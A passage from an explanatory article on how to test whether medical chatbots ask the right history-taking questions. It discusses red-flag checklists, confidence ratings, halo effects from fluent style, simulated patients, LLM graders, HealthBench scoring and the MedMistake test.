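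The comparison may favor AMIE because the human clinicians couldn't explain and advise as they went, as they normally do. However, a separate experiment by Fang and colleagues suggests that delaying the answer helps, since models did worse when they could answer early. A system that can't give the patient a diagnosis may be less likely to settle on one after two questions.

This arrangement would also have spared the patient who became anxious about cancer. A doctor could have seen cancer on AMIE's list, asked a few more questions and decided whether to mention it.

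The list helps only if the doctor reads it, however. Clinicians in the Boston study returned surveys for 60 visits, and for 16 they reported having had no chance to review AMIE's transcript or summary beforehand. A doctor who does read a tidy history may trust it too much, a risk the supervisors raised in interviews. Collecting a history separately also doesn't guarantee a better diagnosis. The out-of-hours trial of a history-taking app found no improvement in diagnostic accuracy.

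Delay is the other drawback. The woman with the headache wrote at eight in the evening, and an intake system with no doctor available would have left her waiting. Some services do keep doctors available. At the French company Alan, for example, a physician has to rate each reply from the chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes. Even that system would need an exception to send a patient with a possible bleed to hospital immediately.

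### Making the model state its doubt

A model can also use its own uncertainty to decide whether to keep asking questions. In 2024, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues tested this with MediQ, a framework in which a model starts with a patient's basic details and main complaint and can question a simulated patient. Telling models to ask questions when needed made their diagnoses worse. The researchers then added a separate step at each turn, in which the model rated its confidence and asked another question if the rating was too low. This improved diagnostic accuracy by a little over 20%, although the models still did worse than when they received the full case at the start.

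Requiring a model to give a rating in a separate step before it answers seems to matter more than giving it a general instruction, which also did little for the newer models that Handler and colleagues tested. The rating requires the model to assess whether it has enough information, whereas a general instruction lets it write a fluent answer without doing so.

But the method depends on accurate ratings. AMIE became more confident during the conversation whether or not its leading diagnosis was right, so a rule that ended the interview at a set level of confidence could have ended it just as readily on a wrong diagnosis. In the headache case, even if a chatbot were correctly 98% sure that there was no bleed, a rule based on confidence alone would let it stop without asking about onset. Making that question mandatory would prevent this.

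## How to measure competence separately from fluency

A developer who requires a system to ask when symptoms began still has to check that it does so, asks whatever else the case calls for, and acts on the answers. An overall mark for each transcript is a poor check, because a good conversational manner can raise it. A safer method is to have clinicians list the necessary questions before anyone reads a transcript, then have different people mark whether the system asked them and how well it conversed.

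### Setting up the test

The evaluators need cases in which the patient has a red flag but mentions it only if asked. If the woman with the headache had written in her first message that the pain hit her within seconds, even a system that asked no questions would have had the decisive fact. Each dangerous case also needs a matching harmless case, with the same first message but a reassuring answer when the system asks. Otherwise, a system could get every decision about urgency right by sending everyone to hospital.

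An easy way to produce test cases is to delete facts from complete ones. *When and What to Ask* (2026) describes a test that does this with exam questions and uses the deleted facts as a checklist of what the model should ask about. For a boy with a swollen abdomen, the checklist has six items, including his exact age, vital signs, diet and where he comes from. The checklist will lack any danger sign that the exam writer left out, so clinicians still need to review it.

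Several clinicians should independently write down the facts a case requires and then agree on one list, because one person's list is likely to have gaps. Even published tests seem to have them. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, had five language models examine the marking criteria of HealthBench Professional, an OpenAI test based on clinicians' conversations with chatbots. By majority vote, the models flagged 89% of the conversations as having no criterion for something the prompt called for. No clinician checked the votes, which often differed on individual flaws, so the figure is rough.

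The clinicians also give each item a weight. In the history-taking trainer that Liu and colleagues built, an item is worth between half a point and two points, depending on how much it helps the diagnosis. A safety test should also account for potential harm, because the question about onset matters even though a bleed is still unlikely when the patient answers "yes".

Each item should cover a single fact. If an item reads "asks about at least one of fever, stiff neck or weakness", a system gets full marks for asking about fever alone. Dixit and Hosseini split such items into separate ones and had the same graders mark the same answers again. Scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 percentage points. Splitting items that required several things at once raised scores on the affected conversations by about 19 points, because partial answers now earned some credit. Splitting the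 items didn't change the ranking of six models compared under the same graders.

Graders also need to know that negative findings count, so a record stating that the patient has no headache has covered headache. Nogales, Denizon and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits of Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Clinical Record Rubric Evaluation*, had to explain this explicitly to language models that were marking medical students' records.

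The evaluators then run every conversation with the same simulated patient and the same limit on turns. They should run each case several times, because a model may ask a question in one run and omit it in the next.

One group of graders marks the list, and a different group rates only how smooth, well-formed and professional the system's language is. To keep polish from influencing the first group, evaluators could show those graders the questions and answers without the sympathy and explanations. Diagnosis and advice need separate marks because a system can obtain a fact and then fail to use it, as GPT-4o did with the stiff neck in the Oxford trial.

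### Coverage, recall and the gap

Three numbers summarize the results for a transcript:

Weighted coverage = weights of the items obtained ÷ weights of all items

Red-flag recall = red flags obtained ÷ red flags on the list

Gap = rescaled style − weighted coverage

Style ratings usually run from 1 to 5, so subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 puts them on the same 0-to-1 scale as coverage.

In an invented example, the list for a case has 10 ordinary items weighted 1 each and 5 red flags weighted 3 each, for a total weight of 25.

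| | Transcript A | Transcript B |
|---|---|---|
| Style rating | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Ordinary items obtained | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Red flags obtained | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Weighted coverage | 11 ÷ 25 = 0.44 | 22 ÷ 25 = 0.88 |
| Red-flag recall | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Rescaled style | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Gap | +0.51 | −0.23 |

Transcript A reads better and contains one more ordinary item than Transcript B, but it omits four of the five red flags. A single score combining style and coverage would hide much of this. If the two are weighted equally, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.77, but A scores higher than B if style counts for more than about 60% of the total.

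B has the higher coverage under any weighting that counts a red flag as more than a quarter of an ordinary item. But weights can't replace the separate figure for red flags. A third transcript with all 10 ordinary items and four of the five red flags would also have a coverage of 0.88. If the missing red flag were the speed of onset, that system could tell a woman with a bleed to go to bed. A reader could see from its red-flag recall of 0.8 that it had missed one.

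The gap between a system's style and coverage scores is a warning sign, not a score to optimize. A system that writes badly and asks little has a gap near zero, and a developer could shrink the gap by making the prose worse. A style score of 0.95 and a coverage score of 0.95 also don't represent equal quality, so gaps are worth comparing only between systems tested on the same cases and scored by the same graders.

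### A quality scale and a count of faults

For *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions* (2026), Xu, Yang and colleagues put 20 questions about pulmonary contusion, a bruise of the lung, to the three chatbots in August 2026. Physicians who didn't know which chatbot had written each answer rated it on several quality scales and also recorded its specific faults, such as omissions, fabricated content and outdated advice.

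| Chatbot | Median overall quality (out of 5) | Answers with at least one fault | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.6) | 4.5 | 9 of 20 | 5 |
| DeepSeek (V4-Pro) | 4.0 | 9 of 20 | 4 |
| Doubao (Seed-2.1) | 4.0 | 18 of 20 | 14 |

DeepSeek and Doubao had the same median quality score, but twice as many of Doubao's answers as DeepSeek's had a fault. ChatGPT's median score was close to the maximum, although almost half of its answers had a fault. Of the 44 faults, 23 were omissions.

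The quality ratings reflected some of the difference. Doubao received more low ratings than DeepSeek and scored clearly lower on scales with several separate items. The physicians also agreed more closely on those itemized scales, with an intraclass correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement) between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with 0.62 on the overall scale.

The same physicians counted the faults and gave the ratings, so either task could have influenced the other. The study also covered single answers to well-formed questions, where an omission was information the patient was not given. In a consultation, an omission may instead be a question that the system never asked.

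### An experiment to isolate the halo effect

Researchers can measure how much a system's manner raises its marks for history-taking by varying the manner and content of the same consultation independently.

They start with a complete consultation and write it in a plain style and a polished one. They then make a second copy of each version with the key questions, and the patient's answers to them, removed. Each grader sees only one of the four versions of a given case and rates the history-taking. With invented ratings out of 5, the results might look like this:

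| | Complete | Key questions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Polished | 4.4 | 4.0 |

If the graders judged history-taking alone, the two rows would be identical. Here polish raises the score by 0.7 points on average, as much as omitting the questions lowers it. Polish also hides the omission, because removing the questions lowers the score by a full point in the plain version but only 0.4 in the polished one.

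Polishing the text must not add medical content, and it shouldn't make the text longer, since length alone can raise confidence. When researchers remove key questions, they should replace them with harmless ones, such as a second question about sleep, because graders might notice a shorter interview. The final advice should stay the same in all four versions.

Researchers could also use the same transcripts to test the marking forms. If polish raises an overall rating but doesn't change the score on a question-by-question checklist, the checklist protects better against bias from fluency. Researchers could then have language models grade the transcripts, to see whether polish affects automated graders more or less than physicians.

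The later Dr Fox experiments used this kind of design for lectures. In medical AI, Denecke and Gabarron came fairly close when they varied both the accuracy and firmness of short chatbot replies, but their readers were members of the public and the replies weren't consultations. It is unclear whether anyone has run the full experiment on a medical AI system's consultations.

### Long interviews and expert shortcuts

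Checklists give higher scores for asking more questions. A system can cover every item by working through 60 standard questions without understanding the case, while an experienced doctor may need only ten and lose marks for skipping the rest.

In the 1999 study *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, Brian Hodges and colleagues had medical students, residents and experienced family doctors, 14 of each, interview simulated patients. The experienced doctors received the highest overall ratings but the lowest checklist marks. A halo effect could explain part of their lead in the overall ratings, but their low checklist marks are very unlikely to mean that they knew less medicine than the students.

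Mohamed and colleagues had three resident physicians and five language models question the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases, with a limit of 20 turns. The residents diagnosed 48% of cases correctly after an average of about seven turns, and the models diagnosed 27% correctly after about 12. In seven turns, the residents probably left much of the 24-field record blank, so scoring them on how much of it they filled could have made them look worse than the models despite their more accurate diagnoses.

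In the main part of that study, HuatuoGPT covered 37% of the record and MiniMax-M2.5 covered 12%, yet both diagnosed about 36% of cases correctly. The coverage measure counted every field equally, which is a good reason to use weights and keep the list short.

Doctors' overall ratings don't always reward breadth either. In the Japanese OSCE that Oshimi and Lopez Vera studied, the number of history components a student covered did not predict the overall rating once the other marks were taken into account, but how thoroughly the student explored the current illness did. The assessors may have overlooked gaps, or they may have reasonably cared more about depth. So many students scored near the top that the data can't show which explanation is right.

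Evaluators can make indiscriminate questioning less rewarding by reporting coverage after, say, 5, 10 and 15 questions. They should also credit any question that obtains the relevant fact, since "How did it start?" may reveal the speed of onset just as well as a direct question.

Evaluators learn much more, though with more work, if they also have physicians interview the same patients under the same limits and score them on the same list. If experienced physicians regularly skip an item, it may not belong on the list, the limit may be too tight, or the physicians may be making a mistake. The clinicians who wrote the list should find out why the item was skipped before changing the list.

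### Patients who reveal too much or too little

A simulated patient who answers "How are you feeling?" with the whole case history makes any interviewer look thorough, while one who says "I'm not sure" about facts in the script makes good questions look useless.

Mohamed and colleagues checked for this before choosing a language model to play the patient. They marked the patient's replies against three rules. If the record contained the answer, the reply had to match it, and if the record had no answer, the patient had to say so. If the doctor asked about a symptom not in the record, the patient had to deny having it.

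That last rule keeps the model from inventing symptoms, but it can falsely reassure the interviewer. A record may omit a stiff neck simply because nobody checked for one, and the simulated patient would still say "no." Case writers should specify the answer for every red flag.

The researchers also tried different patient models on 100 cases, with GPT-4o as the doctor. GPT-4o's diagnostic accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points. This suggests that the choice of patient model has little effect on average accuracy, although two simulated patients could lead to the same accuracy while revealing different facts.

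A simple safeguard is to record whether the system asked about each item or the patient volunteered it. If the patient volunteers a red flag in a case designed to test questioning, the simulation is faulty and evaluators should discard that run. They should also repeat some cases with terse and rambling patients, because the way patients talk affected accuracy even when the facts stayed the same. Trained actors can then play the patient in a smaller number of cases to check that the results don't depend on the patient being software.

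### Graders with the same blind spots

Marking thousands of transcripts by hand is expensive, so most large tests use a language model as the grader. But a grader that would leave out a question about blood thinners may also fail to flag that omission in another model's transcript.

Giving the grader a written answer key reduces this problem. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tested language models as graders of 24 open-ended exam questions. When the models had an explicit marking scheme, the choice of grader explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the scheme and the official answer, the graders' reliability fell from 0.89 to 0.63 and the scores rose. Marking a consultation is harder than marking an exam answer, but the clinicians' list serves the same purpose as the answer key.

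Dixit and Hosseini also found that models agreed well on whether an answer met a given criterion but poorly on which criteria were flawed. This suggests that models are better at applying a list of criteria than at judging whether it is sound, so clinicians are needed most for writing the list.

Detailed instructions can also improve a model's marking. When Liu and colleagues gave a language model only a minimal prompt, its total marks for students' histories agreed poorly with teachers' marks on the two harder cases, with intraclass correlations of 0.41 and 0.50. The researchers then split complex items into simple ones, added examples, and required the model to quote the part of the conversation that justified each mark. Software checked that the quotation existed. The correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.97.

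The quotations are especially useful for safety, because the most dangerous marking error is giving credit for a red-flag question the system never asked. That error is harder to make when the grader has to quote the question.

Nogales and colleagues show how common such errors can be. They had language models mark 79 records written by medical students against lists of 48 or 49 items. Their best setup, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreed with the professors on 94% of the items the professors had accepted, but on only 60% of those they had rejected as missing or wrong.

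The professors had also made mistakes. Three experienced colleagues reviewed the disagreements and sided with the model in 64% of them, which raised the 60% figure to 83%. The corrected figure may be too high, because the reviewers could consult the model's reasoning and didn't check for errors that the model and the original professor shared. Newer models may do better.

To find shared errors, experts need to mark a random sample of transcripts without seeing the automated marks. The sample needs to include transcripts in which the grader found nothing wrong. Mohamed and colleagues did something similar for diagnoses. Three residents labeled 300 conversations, and the researchers used 100 to refine the grader's instructions and 200 to test it. In the test, GPT-4o's verdicts matched the residents' majority verdict on about 88 to 90% of conversations. A grader can match experts on diagnoses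 but still differ from them on which questions were missing, so a test of history-taking needs its own check.

### Rare omissions

A good average can conceal a failure that would kill someone. Suppose a system asks about each of five red flags 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its average recall is 0.95, but it misses at least one red flag in almost a quarter of cases:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

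Evaluators should report the share of cases in which a system caught every red flag, and name each red flag it missed. A system would have to complete about 300 cases without a miss before evaluators could be 95% confident that it misses a red flag in fewer than 1% of similar cases.

An average over different skills can hide even frequent omissions, as GPT-5.5's top overall score from Niu and colleagues did. Reporting dangerous errors separately can reveal differences that general accuracy misses. In older results from its GPT-5 evaluations, OpenAI compared several models on difficult health conversations and on urgent ones. Its o3 model had slightly more inaccuracies than o1 on the difficult conversations (12.9% compared with 11.1%), but a much lower error rate in urgent situations (3.4% compared with 18.5%). Someone choosing between them by general accuracy would have picked o1, the more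 dangerous model in urgent situations.

### What HealthBench measures

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is one of the best-known tests of health chatbots. It contains 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 marking criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. GPT-4.1 marks the responses, and its marks agreed with doctors' marks about as well as doctors' marks agreed with each other.

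Each conversation ends with a user message, and the model writes the next reply. One of the seven themes, context-seeking, covers conversations that lack important details, where a good reply asks for them. This measures whether a model asks at a given moment, but the test ends before the user answers, so it can't show whether the model would understand the answer or ask a sensible second question.

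*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a scoring system in which each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A reply's score is the total for the criteria it meets divided by the total positive points available, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.

In one of their examples, a clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding into a joint and has falling blood pressure. The reply earned 7 points for mentioning fluids but lost 10 for not telling the clinician to call for emergency help. Its total was −3 out of a possible 25, which is raised to 0. A penalty this large stops good advice elsewhere from making up for a dangerous omission, and a test of red-flag questions could penalise missed questions in the same way.

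Other criteria are easier to satisfy with a professional tone. In another example, a user demands the cause of a headache and refuses to give more information. The two criteria for this example reward suitable hedging and a recommendation to seek professional advice, so a reply could meet both without mentioning sudden onset or any other danger sign.

Ravichandran and colleagues list scores of 0.46 for GPT-5, 0.40 for GPT-5.1 and 0.42 for GPT-5.2 on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations. They work for the company behind Dr. Info, a clinical assistant that scored 0.68 in their own evaluation. Dr. Info scored highest on communication (0.75) and lowest on completeness (0.58), with 0.62 for context-seeking. These category scores are worth checking separately even when a system's total is high.

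Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that in April 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional in the ChatGPT for Clinicians service and 48.1 on its own. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and replies written by physicians scored 43.7. OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. The scores combine asking for information with everything else the criteria cover, so they don't show which model asks better questions.

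OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. Physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians compared these with replies from several models. Replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users, missed a red flag or needed referral less often than the physicians' replies did. They also failed to ask for necessary context less often, but OpenAI did not publish the rates for either kind of error.

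This suggests that current chatbots don't necessarily ask less than doctors do. The doctors had plenty of time, but they were writing a single reply to a transcript, which is not how they normally question patients. A fairer test of history-taking would let chatbots and doctors each conduct the whole interview, as Mohamed and colleagues did with older models.

### Turning past mistakes into a test

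Developers also need to know whether an update has fixed a particular omission. Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*, built a system called MedMistake for this purpose. One language model plays a patient and another plays the doctor. Automated judges look for mistakes in the conversation, and a model turns each mistake into a short patient message meant to provoke the same error. The system sends the message to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and keeps it if either repeats the mistake.

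The process produced 7,010 mistakes, of which 3,390 recurred. Mistakes about patient safety and triage recurred 74% of the time, compared with 3% for lifestyle advice. Medical experts then reviewed 299 of the recurring ones and confirmed 211 distinct mistakes, which became the final test.

GPT-5.2 did best of the 12 models, handling 53% of the test items correctly, compared with 44% for GPT-5, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 15% for GPT-4o. No model got more than three of the nine urgency items right, and six models got none. Some items concern a specific missing question, such as one about a patient's kidney and liver history. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed that item, while both Claude models and Gemini 3 Pro failed it.

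The researchers kept only items that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had already failed, so the test is hard by design, and these scores don't mean that GPT-5.2 mishandles about half of its consultations. Nine items are too few to rank models on urgency. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier.

MedMistake also depends heavily on one grader. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the original conversations, extracted the mistakes, wrote the new messages and decided whether other models had repeated the errors. The experts rejected more than a quarter of the items they reviewed, which removed many of Gemini's false alarms. But they reviewed only mistakes that Gemini had found, so they couldn't catch omissions it had missed. Developers can use MedMistake to retest known failures after each update, but they need lists from clinicians to find failures that Gemini missed.
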